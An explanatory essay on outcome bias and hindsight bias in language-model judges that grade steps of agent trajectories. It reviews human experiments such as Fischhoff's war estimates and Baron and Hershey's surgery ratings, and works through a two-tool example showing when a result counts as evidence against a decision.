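# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in judges that assign credit and blame

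## Judging a decision after its result is known

Outcome bias and hindsight bias are errors people make when they judge a decision whose result they already know. Outcome bias means rating a decision better or worse because of its result, when the result gives no further evidence about the information or reasoning behind it. Hindsight bias means overestimating, after learning the result, how likely or foreseeable it was beforehand. Psychologists have measured these errors since the 1970s and 1980s in people who read about operations, wars, floods and gambles.

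The same situation now comes up with agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by taking actions and reading the results. Developers often have another language model mark the steps in an agent's finished work as good or bad, frequently with access to the outcome. These marks can be used in training to make the agent more or less likely to repeat a step, so a judge that mistakes bad luck for bad judgment could teach the agent to avoid choices that were right.

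### Trajectories, rewards and credit

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run: its steps, the observations it received and the final result. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of human checks on model judges, treats a trajectory as an ordered list of messages that contain what the user and the agent wrote, which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. A step is a single call to the model or to a tool, with its output. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how to train such agents, reports runs of ten to more than a hundred turns. It cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software-repair tasks, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

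For many of these tasks, the only dependable score comes at the end. The benchmark τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests, grades a run by comparing the shop's final database with the state it should have reached and checking that the agent gave the customer the required confirmations. It does not score the steps in between. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, must then spread one number over dozens of choices. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* that rewards for the outcome alone do this in the simplest way, by giving every action in the trajectory the same credit. In Zhang's example, an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and then dozens of correct moves, and training penalizes all of them equally. In a successful run, wasted steps get the same credit as useful ones.

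Credit is the share of a run's result that a training procedure assigns to one step and uses to make that step more or less likely, and blame is negative credit. The standard formula for the right share uses two averages over everything that might happen next. V(s) is the final reward the agent can expect from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the final reward it can expect if it takes action a there. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s), which reinforcement learning calls the advantage, measures how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. A finished trajectory contains only one of the things that might have happened, which causes most of the difficulty of judging from it.

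### Judges that see the ending and judges that do not

A language-model judge is a language model whose prompt asks for a verdict on somebody else's work. *AJ-Bench* (2026) prints a simple example of such a prompt. It contains the task instruction, the trajectory and a few guidelines (be impartial, look for errors, consider whether the steps follow logically), and it requires an explanation followed by a verdict in a fixed format, true if the agent completed the task and false if it failed. That judge grades the run as a whole, while the judges in *Counsel* write a short critique of each step and then mark whether the step contains an error. A process score is a grade for how the agent did the work, as opposed to whether it succeeded.

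Models are used as judges mostly because they save human time. Pisupati and colleagues cite an estimate that a person needs about two hours to annotate a single trajectory on SWE-bench. A model's judgments are also easy to turn into a training signal. *AgentEvolver* (2025) converts a model's GOOD or BAD label on each step into a reward of +1 or −1. *StraTA* (2026) has the agent reread its finished run and penalizes the steps it flags as unhelpful. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a known success and estimates how necessary each action was to it.

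A hindsight judge scores steps after seeing the whole trajectory, usually including its result. A blind judge scores a step without seeing the result or anything else that happened after it. The *Counsel* judges are blind. Each one receives only what the agent had in front of it at that step, plus the agent's output. The people who checked those judges' marks read the complete trajectory, including future steps, so they judged with hindsight. *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto in Amstat News, describes a stricter rule used by a group of professional poker players. When they debrief a difficult hand, the speaker describes the situation without revealing what she did or how the hand ended.

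Outcome disclosure means telling a judge whether the run succeeded or failed, and it can happen by accident. A trajectory that ends in an error message or a customer's thanks reveals the result even if someone has deleted the "failed" or "succeeded" line.

Letting the judge read past a decision can help, because some steps make sense only in light of later ones. Liu and colleagues used a text game of household tasks, one of which is to put a heated mug on a table. An agent standing at the table with a cold mug has to walk away from its goal, and the reason becomes clear a few steps later, at the microwave. The researchers took successful runs that included such situations and asked six models whether the agent's next move had helped. Each model judged the move twice, once with the trajectory up to that move and once with the full trajectory, with any label that gave the outcome masked. All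 six gave the move a higher average score when they saw the full trajectory. The average from JEV, a commercial model, rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That result is a little hard to interpret because every one of those runs succeeded, so a judge that scores everything higher once it detects a success would produce the same rise. Liu and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and their further tests suggest that much depends on the question in the prompt. The ambiguity is general, because the part of the record that explains a step also reveals the outcome.

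### How good the choice was, and how likely the result was

Knowing the result of a decision causes both hindsight bias and outcome bias, but they distort different judgments. *Looking back on the London Olympics* (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015) separates them with the case of a surgeon whose patient dies after a risky operation. An observer with hindsight bias exaggerates how foreseeable the death was, while an observer with outcome bias thinks less of the decision to operate, or of the surgeon, because the patient died.

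Hindsight bias and outcome bias also respond to different features of the result. Hindsight bias can follow from knowing any result, whether good, bad or neutral. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) calls it "creeping determinism", the feeling that events could hardly have gone otherwise. Outcome bias requires a welcome or unwelcome result. An observer might rate a surgeon lower simply because a patient died and someone seems to deserve blame, without any view on how likely the death was.

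Otto illustrates the difference in vantage point with a statistical example. When a series of measurements jumps suddenly to a new level, a forecast that uses only past data stays near the old level for a few periods before it catches up. A curve that an analyst fits afterwards to all the data starts rising before the jump. It would be unfair to judge the forecast against that curve, because the forecaster didn't have the later data. People who say that a decision maker should have seen something coming are often making the same comparison.

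A decision is sound if it was the best choice given what the decision maker knew at the time, regardless of the result. Biased judges fail to apply this standard. According to *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, an unbiased judge uses only the information that the decision maker had when deciding.

Hindsight bias can feed a harsh verdict on the choice. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, had people read about a farmer whose seasonal workers sleep near a river that flooded two years earlier. This year she expects no flood and spends the protection money on refurbishing the workers' kitchens. In one version the river stays low. In the other a downpour that nobody saw coming floods the lodgings and kills three people. The farmer knows the same things in both. The chain of thought in the readers who learn of the deaths goes roughly like this:

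1. There was a flood, so a flood must have been fairly likely.
2. If it was fairly likely, she should have been aware of a substantial risk.
3. She ignored a risk that she should have been aware of, so she was negligent, and she deserves blame.

Kneer and Skoczeń observe that only the first step in this series of inferences, the probability estimate, is wrong. The rest is reasonable, since people who ignore substantial risks often are negligent. The error is hard to spot in a written verdict because the argument reads well and the verdict doesn't state the mistaken probability.

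Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had already described how a result can affect a verdict both directly and by changing the judged probability. Blank and colleagues doubt that these two effects are always linked. In their survey about the 2012 Olympics, people who were more satisfied with the Games, and people who found the result more foreseeable, tended to think better of the decision to hold them in London, but satisfaction did not appear to work through foreseeability. They expect this to vary from case to case, which seems right, since people are more likely to ask what someone should have foreseen after a fatal flood than after a successful sports event. Because a result can also affect the verdict directly, correcting a judge's probabilities may not remove all of the bias.

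### A choice between two tools

The rest of this discussion uses one example to distinguish outcome bias from hindsight bias. An agent has to complete a task and can use tool A, which works 90% of the time, or tool B, which works 60% of the time. The tools cost the same and give the same result when they work. Both rates are in the log, which the agent could read before choosing and the judge can read afterwards. Choosing A is therefore sound and choosing B is unsound. Either choice can succeed or fail, which gives four cases. Otto's column names these cases, partly with terms from poker, where players call the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out "resulting".

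| Choice | Result | Chance of that result beforehand | Unbiased verdict on the choice | Otto's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A (sound) | Success | 90% | Right choice | Deserved win |
| Tool A (sound) | Failure | 10% | Right choice, same grade as after a success | Bad beat |
| Tool B (unsound) | Success | 60% | Wrong choice | Dumb luck |
| Tool B (unsound) | Failure | 40% | Wrong choice, same grade as after a success | Just deserts |

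An unbiased judge gives tool A the same grade in both of its rows and tool B the same lower grade in both of its rows. The result column makes no difference to the verdict, because the log already contains everything that bears on the choice. A tool that works nine times in ten will fail one time in ten, and when it does, nobody has learned anything about the agent. (Take the rates out of the log and this changes, since a failure would then be some evidence about how reliable the tool is.)

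Suppose the agent picks A and A fails. A judge with hindsight bias puts the chance of that failure well above 10%. A judge with outcome bias may state the 10% correctly and still give the choice a low grade. Asking for both the probability and the grade therefore shows which error the judge is making. A judge who puts A's chance of failure below tool B's 40% should still prefer A, so hindsight bias would have to inflate the 10% more than fourfold before the judge could validly conclude that the agent should have picked B. If a judge faults the choice of A while estimating its risk at 15%, hindsight bias cannot be the whole explanation.

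Suppose an agent chooses between tool A, which succeeds 90% of the time, and tool B, which succeeds 60% of the time. If it picks each tool in half of 100 runs, then on average A succeeds 45 times and fails 5 times, and B succeeds 30 times and fails 20 times. A judge that grades each choice only by its result makes 35 mistakes, because it condemns the 5 sound choices that failed and approves the 30 poor choices that succeeded. Otto regards these lucky successes as the most damaging case, because they are rewarded before anyone notices the flaw, and at this stage they are also much more common than the other mistake. If the agent improves until it picks A in 90 of 100 runs, A fails 9 times and B fails 4 times on average. Sound choices then account for 9 of the 13 failures, about 69%, up from 5 of 25, or 20%. A judge that treats failure as a sign of fault therefore becomes less reliable about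 failures as the agent gets better.

For the agent that chooses evenly, the average success rate is 75%, so the advantage of A is 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15 and that of B is 0.60 − 0.75 = −0.15. Training that uses only the result would give each run its reward, 1 or 0, minus the average, which is +0.25 after a success and −0.75 after a failure. Over many runs with A this averages 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = +0.15, which is A's advantage. The result alone is therefore correct on average but very noisy on any single run, and the noise grows when sixty other steps share the same number. A judge is useful because it could read the log and arrive at +0.15 after one run, even a run in which A failed. A judge that lets the result decide its grade loses this benefit and only repeats a signal that training already had.

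Model judges may have two faults in particular. One is penalizing sound but unlucky moves (the bad beat in the table). For example, the agent picks A, A fails, and the judge writes that the agent should have been more careful. The other is blaming the final steps of a failed run. Suppose the agent copies a customer number wrongly at step 2 and calls tool A at step 9, and A returns an error because no such customer exists. The judge may blame step 9 because the error appears there. Training would then discourage a sound choice of tool and leave the copying mistake as likely as before. A judge could have either fault without the other. It might trace a failure to the correct early step but penalize a reasonable gamble there, or it might allow for bad luck but blame the wrong step for a real mistake.

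## What experiments on people found

Researchers measure both biases in much the same way. They write an account of a decision or event, give it different endings, and compare how people judge the same facts. If the judgments differ consistently, the ending must be the cause.

### Four endings to one war

Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts, about 150 words each, of real events that few of them would have known about. One account covered the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The others covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each came with four possible outcomes. One group of students read the account alone. Four other groups read it with an added sentence saying that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of those groups. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been,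 given the account.

In one run of the war experiment, with 20 students in each group, the average estimates were as follows.

| Outcome of the war | Estimate from students who read no ending | Estimate from students who read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate, peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

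Fischhoff ran six such experiments, which tested 24 endings in all. Every ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened. The difference averaged 10.8 percentage points and ranged from 3.6 to 23.4. Only about 2% of these students gave the reported outcome a probability of 100%.

Fischhoff also expressed the effect as odds. Learning that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it, on average, and outcomes that had looked unlikely gained the most. The largest increase multiplied the odds by 3.5. In the example of the two tools, doubling the odds that tool A fails raises the probability from 10% to about 18%, and multiplying them by 3.5 raises it to 28%. Both are below tool B's 40%, so hindsight bias of the size he measured would not make A look like the worse choice.

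The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated each fact's importance on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses was rated 4.28 by students who read no ending, 5.78 by those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 by those who believed the Gurkhas had won. A judge's written reasons can therefore shift along with the probability the judge assigns to an outcome, which makes them a poor check on that probability.

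Giving an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened is not obviously a mistake. Someone who learns how a war ended has learned something about the war, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can say what the correct probability of a unique event was. His second experiment therefore asked a question with a measurable right answer. He gave 80 other students the accounts with an ending and told them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. The right answer was what the students without an ending had said. The new group's estimates were 9.2 points too high on average, which was not significantly better than the original 10.8.

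In a third experiment, 94 students guessed what students elsewhere, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending overestimated the other students' answers for it by 8.7 points. Trying to set the ending aside reduced its effect by 15% to 20%.

Hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth had students estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the students tried to recall their estimates. They overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to events they believed had not happened.

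### Surgery, roulette wheels and decks of cards

Baron and Hershey wanted to isolate the direct effect of a result on a verdict, so they stated the probabilities and told their subjects that the decision maker had no other relevant information.

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Subjects rated the decision from 3 ("clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable") through 0 (both choices equally good) to −3 ("incorrect and inexcusable"). They were reminded to judge the quality of the thinking. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

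The five experiments varied the decisions and the scales.

| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Scale | Difference between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery and medical tests | −30 to 30 | 4.97 for surgery that a physician chose, 4.15 for surgery that a patient chose, 3.50 for tests |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.91 |
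| 4 | 29 | Surgery and tests, plus the physician's future competence | −30 to 30 for the decision, around 0 to 100 for competence | 2.90 for the decision, 3.41 for competence |
| 5 | 111 | Another student's choice between decks of cards | Willingness to let that student choose again | Rose for 18 people and fell for 1 after wins; rose for 5 and fell for 20 after losses |

Baron and Hershey's first four experiments probably understate outcome bias, because every subject rated both the successful and the failed version of each case. The two versions were far apart in the questionnaire, but many subjects said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. In the first experiment, subjects rated the two versions equally in 46% of pairs, the success higher in 44%, and the failure higher in 9%.

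The gambles in the third experiment give the cleanest evidence because nobody can know more about a fair roulette wheel than its odds. In the medical cases, a reader might suspect that the physician had noticed something the account left out. In one gamble, a man chooses between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On average, subjects rated his decision to gamble as good when he won (7.5) and bad when he lost (−6.5).

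Subjects' ratings also depended on what the rejected option would have paid. When the man took the $200, they rated his choice 9.3 on average if he then found out that he would have won the $300, and 15.1 if he found out that he would have won nothing. A judge who can see how the other option would have turned out can therefore be swayed by that result as well.

The fourth experiment removed more possible justifications for using the result. The physician who made the decision never performed the procedure and had no say in who did. Subjects predicted the physician's future competence, supposedly to help patients choose a doctor, and a single death or recovery still changed the prediction.

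The fifth experiment was the only one in which no subject saw both versions. The subjects, students in a decision-making class that Baron taught, imagined another student betting $20 for the two of them on drawing a red card. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck, with 26 red cards, or a "mystery" deck of unknown composition. In some versions, the other student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching is sensible after a loss, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck holds fewer red ones, but questionable after a win, so the student who lost had reasoned better. Yet among subjects whose trust in the other student changed, 13 of 14 trusted the winner more and 12 of 15 trusted the loser less.

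In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight subjects whether results ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had not let the result influence them, but those four had rated the successes between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher than the matching failures.

In the fourth experiment everyone answered in writing, and most said that results were irrelevant. Of those who disagreed, some thought that good luck was a lasting trait of certain doctors. Others took a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, which is often reasonable but which the experiment's setup made inapplicable. The bias remained when the researchers excluded the ratings of people who thought that the result should count.

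### Repeating the experiments

*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a 2023 study by Sriraj Aiyer and colleagues, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, far more than the original 20. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, and each person read only one version of the case. When a physician had decided to operate, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient had decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

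Psychologists often report such differences as d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Here d was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. In the original study, the same cases gave 0.53 and 0.21, though the designs differ, so the comparison is not exact.

Some features of the replication may have enlarged the effect. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer a few comprehension questions, including whether the operation had succeeded. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have drawn attention to the result or hinted that it mattered. Some participants also objected that the physician should have left the choice to the patient. More people raised this objection when the patient died (29) than when he recovered (16), which might partly explain why the gap was wider for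 physicians.

Neither the original nor the replication included a group that learned no result, so we cannot tell from their figures whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both. A test of a model judge needs this third group to separate the two effects.

The replication differs most from the original on whether people think they should take the outcome into account. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), participants' average answer was above 4 in every version. Only 44 of 705 participants chose 1 or 2. Those 44 still rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96), but the size of that gap is uncertain because the group is so small.

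Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with using the result, at least when asked just after they had done it. They were still mistaken if the aim was to judge whether the decision was sound, but telling them to be careful would hardly help if they thought they already were. Developers who use human verdicts as the standard for a model judge should not assume that the people who gave those verdicts were trying to ignore the result.

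The record for hindsight bias is more mixed. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the replication catalogue of the open-science project FORRT, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work, of which one succeeded and two failed. The successful one, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021), repeated the experiment in which people try to answer as if they did not know the outcome. It found an average effect size of d = 0.60 among 890 participants.

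Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between those who knew the ending and those who did not. Their combined effect across all comparisons was d = 0.12, with a reported interval of 0.07 to 0.37, which is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint. The catalogue's other failure, by Pinto (2024), studied the same topic and describes its result in almost the same words, so it may well be an earlier report of the same data. If so, there is one success and one failure, and the success had the larger sample.

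*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault et al., 2004) combined 252 estimates from 95 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.39. Hindsight bias is probably real but moderate, and a single experiment with unfamiliar stories could easily miss it.

### Jurors, doctors and coaches

Students who rate an imaginary surgeon have nothing at stake. Other researchers have studied people who apply a legal standard, review their own profession or make decisions for a living.

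Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked participants to judge a city's decision not to pay a watchman, who could have kept its drawbridge from blocking the river and flooding nearby property. One group had only the information the city had when it made the decision, and judged whether the watchman was necessary. The other group also knew that the flood had happened, and judged whether the city had been negligent. Under the rule given to both groups, the city should have acted if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Only 24% of the first group thought the watchman was necessary, while 57% of the second found the city negligent.

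That is a difference of 33 points in verdicts, three times the average shift that Fischhoff found in probabilities. The 10% threshold may be part of the reason. Someone who would have put the probability of the flood at 8% might put it at 12% after learning that it happened. The estimate moves by only four points, but the verdict changes from careful to negligent. In the same way, a small bias can change the label given by a judge that has to answer GOOD or BAD.

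Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and the patient had suffered either temporary or permanent harm. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. 112 practising anesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate or less than appropriate, or said that they could not judge. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. Ratings were significantly harsher for the permanent harm in 15 of the 21 pairs.

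These reviewers knew the work, so expertise alone does not seem to prevent the error. Some may have taken a permanent injury as evidence of a lapse that the summary left out, which would be a fairer use of the outcome. Experience might still help a little, since Aiyer and colleagues cite a study in which more senior doctors showed less outcome bias.

Scientists reviewing papers show a similar bias. In *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent each journal reviewer one of two invented manuscripts, which were almost identical except that one reported that a treatment made a difference and the other reported that it did not. About 97% of reviewers recommended the positive version for publication, against 80% for the other. Reviewers of the positive version also scored the methods section higher, although its text was the same, and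 found fewer of the planted errors. A judge that grades an agent's process after reading that the run succeeded has much the same task.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that professional basketball coaches changed their strategy, such as the starting line-up, more often after a narrow loss than after a narrow win, even when everyone had expected the team to lose. A team that wins by a point has played about as well as one that loses by a point, so the result of a very close game is almost no evidence of whether the coach chose the right players.

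Pressure from owners and fans could explain part of this, since a coach who changes nothing after a defeat may look complacent. The study still adds to the others, because the coaches acted on the result instead of only grading someone else.

### Why people cannot set the result aside

Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people absorb a result into everything else they know about the event. A reader who learns that the British won the war reinterprets their severe setbacks as a useful lesson for the officers, and cannot then recover the earlier view. This would explain why trying to ignore the result helped so little.

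Work on numerical estimates supports this view. In one method, people estimate quantities such as the populations of countries, learn some of the true figures, and then try to recall their original estimates. Their recollections shift towards the true figures. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an earlier finding that this happened even to people who had learned only the figures for other countries. Those people also made better estimates for countries they had not seen before. The paper's own replication, in which 300 people estimated the sugar content of foods, gave similar results. On this account, hindsight bias is a by-product of ordinary learning. People updated their general sense of the subject, which was useful, but could no longer reconstruct what they had thought before.

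Another explanation is that people who know the ending can build a causal story by starting there and working back to the beginning. Fischhoff compares this with solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could get lost. He also found that students who knew an ending gave more reasons for their estimates than students who did not. Knowing the ending makes reasons easier to find, so a long and confident justification doesn't show that a judge has avoided the bias.

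Fischhoff mentions a simpler possibility as well. People may start from 100%, because the thing did happen, and then not come down far enough.

Self-flattery probably contributes to hindsight bias. *Looking backward and forward on hindsight bias* (Ackerman, Bernstein and colleagues) discusses motivation alongside memory, and Fischhoff remarks that people enjoy believing they would have known all along. People who find the past unsurprising see little reason to revise their ideas. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) therefore treats the bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn.

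Outcome bias needs its own explanation because it appears even when the probabilities are fixed. Baron and Hershey suspected that the result directs people's attention, so that a death on the operating table makes the risk of death seem a more important argument. To test this, they asked subjects how important the arguments for and against each choice were. When a physician had chosen surgery, subjects gave more weight to the arguments that fitted the result. They did not do this when the patient had chosen or when the decision was about a medical test, but they still showed outcome bias in those cases, so attention can be only part of the cause.

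Aiyer and colleagues found that after a success, participants were somewhat more likely to think that most people would have chosen the operation (4.04 against 3.78 on a five-point scale). In an unplanned analysis, this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the outcome bias, leaving most of it unexplained.

### Which remedies helped

Simply warning people about hindsight bias has done little to reduce it. Kamin and Rachlinski told a third group about the flood and explicitly instructed them to avoid hindsight bias. In that group, 56% found the city negligent, compared with 57% of those who were told about the flood but not warned. In *Auditory Hindsight Bias*, Bernstein and colleagues (2012) played people distorted recordings of words. Those who already knew the word overestimated how many others would recognise it, even after being told about the error and asked to avoid it. Baron and Hershey's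 subjects showed outcome bias even though most of them already agreed, without a warning, that the result should not count.

Asking people to argue for a different result has worked better. In *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) had people read about scientific experiments. Readers who learned a finding were too confident that it would come out the same way again. The overconfidence shrank but did not disappear when readers also had to explain how the opposite finding could have happened. Chen and colleagues replicated the overconfidence effect with 608 people (d = 0.40), according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

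In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked neuropsychologists to read a patient's history and estimate the probability of several diagnoses. Some had been told which diagnosis was supposedly correct. Those who also had to write down one reason for each possible diagnosis showed hindsight bias less often.

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list either a few or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, probably because they struggled to think of that many and took the difficulty as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way. Asking for one good reason for each alternative is therefore safer than asking for a long list.

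The order in which people learn things seems to affect outcome bias. In *Overcoming the Outcome Bias* (Sezer and colleagues, 2016), participants judged people whose good intentions had led to bad results, or whose bad intentions had led to good ones. Participants gave intentions more weight if they had concentrated on them before learning the result. The researchers had expected side-by-side comparison to help too, but it made participants rely more on results. This effect is worth testing for in any judge that will compare a failed run with a successful one. Aiyer and colleagues also mention work by Savani and King (2015), in which people showed less outcome bias when they attributed results to outside forces.

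Scientific journals have a remedy that does not rely on reviewers' self-control. In a format called Registered Reports, reviewers assess the question and methods, and the journal decides whether to publish, before the researchers have any results. When the result is already known, Baron and Hershey suggest reconsidering a decision that turned out badly from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time.

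## When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

The remedies that psychologists have tried aim to keep the result out of the verdict. Whether it belongs there depends on what the verdict is for, so the owner of a judge has to decide that before building one. Someone who asks whether a step was good could mean any of these questions:

- Was the choice sound, given what the agent knew at the time?
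- Did the choice contribute to the result?
- Should the agent act differently next time?

A prompt that allows only GOOD or BAD as answers doesn't specify whether the judge should grade the decision or its result, so the judge may interpret the labels differently from one step to the next.

### One step, three answers

In the earlier example, tool A works 90% of the time and tool B works 60% of the time, and both rates are in the log. One way to decide whether the choice of tool contributed to the result is to ask what would probably have happened if the agent had picked the other tool. We assume here that the tools fail independently.

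| What happened | Was the choice sound? | Did it contribute to the result? | Should the agent choose differently next time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failed through ordinary bad luck | Yes | Probably, since B would have worked 60% of the time | No |
| A failed because it had broken that morning, and nobody had noticed | Yes | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, until someone repairs A |
| A failed because the agent had copied the customer number wrongly several steps earlier | Yes | No, since B would have failed too | No, though it should copy more carefully |
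| B worked | No | Probably not, since A would have worked 90% of the time | Yes |

The agent made the same sound choice in all three failed runs, but the other two answers vary. A judge that correctly reports what contributed to the failure will mark down the choice of A in the first two runs. If the owner then treats those marks as evidence that the choice was unsound, training will penalize the agent for bad luck.

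In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, a study of how language models choose under uncertainty, Helzner (2026) makes a similar distinction. Helzner argues that scoring decisions by their outcomes measures the wrong thing, because an outcome depends partly on how an uncertainty happens to resolve. Outcomes can be a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker has suitable incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

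### Inferring a choice from its result

Still, a judge that has little else to go on should use the result. Suppose that a judge knows how reliable the tools are and learns that a run failed, but cannot see which tool the agent chose. From past experience it considers the two choices equally likely. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, says how far the failure should move it:

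P(B given failure) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 80%

After a failure, the judge should raise its probability that the agent made the unsound choice from 50% to 80%, since B causes 20 of the 25 failures in a hundred such runs. After a success, the judge should lower it only to 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 40%, because both tools usually work, so a success does less to distinguish them.

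The answer also depends on the agent's record. If the agent picks B in only one run out of ten, a failure raises the probability that it picked B from 10% to 0.04 / (0.09 + 0.04), or about 31%. The failure is still evidence against the choice, because it still raises the odds of B fourfold, but the choice was probably sound.

If the judge instead reads the whole trajectory, including the log and the call to tool A, there is no doubt that the agent chose A or that A had a 10% chance of failing. The failure adds no information about either, so the judge's assessment of the decision should not change.

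Between these extremes, a judge might see the agent call a tool but not know whether that tool was the reliable one. Its position is then much like that of the judge that cannot see the call, so a failure should again make it suspect a poor choice.

In general, a result counts against a decision only to the extent that the judge learns something new from it about the decision maker's information or reasoning. The judge can still use some of what it already knows. Anderson, Leventhal and colleagues say in *Belief bias and representation in assessing the Bayesian rationality of others* that an evaluator should set aside knowledge the other person could not have had, but should generally use prior knowledge about the relevant probabilities.

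Even a judge that uses the result properly can miss some faults in reasoning. An agent might pick A because it comes first in an alphabetical list. That is a bad reason, but A works just as often for this agent as for one that chose it after reading the log. The judge can detect the fault only by reading how the agent arrived at its choice.

### Baron and Hershey's account

Baron and Hershey reached the same rule by dividing information about a decision into three kinds. Actor information is what only the decision maker knew at the time. Judge information is what only the judge knows afterwards, such as the result, and joint information is what both know. A result doesn't directly affect the quality of a decision, but it can reasonably change what the judge believes about the actor information. If a judge doesn't know what probabilities a surgeon was working with, a death is some reason to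 think the risk was high.

Baron and Hershey note that a result can be evidence about the decision maker's probabilities but never about the decision maker's values. A patient's death in surgery can suggest that the operation was riskier than it looked, but it cannot show how much he minded the chest pain that led him to choose it.

At the other extreme, someone who knows only the result may reasonably start by assuming that a disaster came from a bad decision. Baron and Hershey give the example of space-shuttle accidents, and note that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. They suspect that outcome bias arises when people apply this generally useful habit to cases where they already know everything relevant.

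Hershey and Baron (1992) state in *Judgment by outcomes* that a result is a valid but imperfect sign of the quality of a decision whenever the decision maker has, or ought to have had, more information than the judge. This rule also covers an agent that could have opened the log and didn't. If the judge cannot see whether the agent opened the log, a failure is some evidence that it skipped this check. The judge should then mark the skipped check as the mistake.

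Lipshitz (1995), also in a paper called *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that Hershey and Baron's argument rested on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent". An example of the plain fallacy is to conclude from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet" that it rained. The corresponding error here would be to reason that bad decisions usually end badly, this one ended badly, and so it was probably a bad decision. That doesn't follow, since 69% of the failures of the agent that rarely picks B come from sound choices. But by Bayes' rule, a bad result does make a bad decision more likely than it was before, whenever bad decisions fail more often than good ones. A judge that tracks how often the agent chooses well can make this inference without committing the fallacy.

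### How far a judge should move

Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, applied this reasoning to juries, which have to decide what a defendant knew before an accident. In his account, a jury can use the accident as evidence only if the defendant was in a position to know about the danger and is now unable or unwilling to reveal everything he knew. The accident then substitutes for the missing information, and it adds nothing if the jury can get that information another way.

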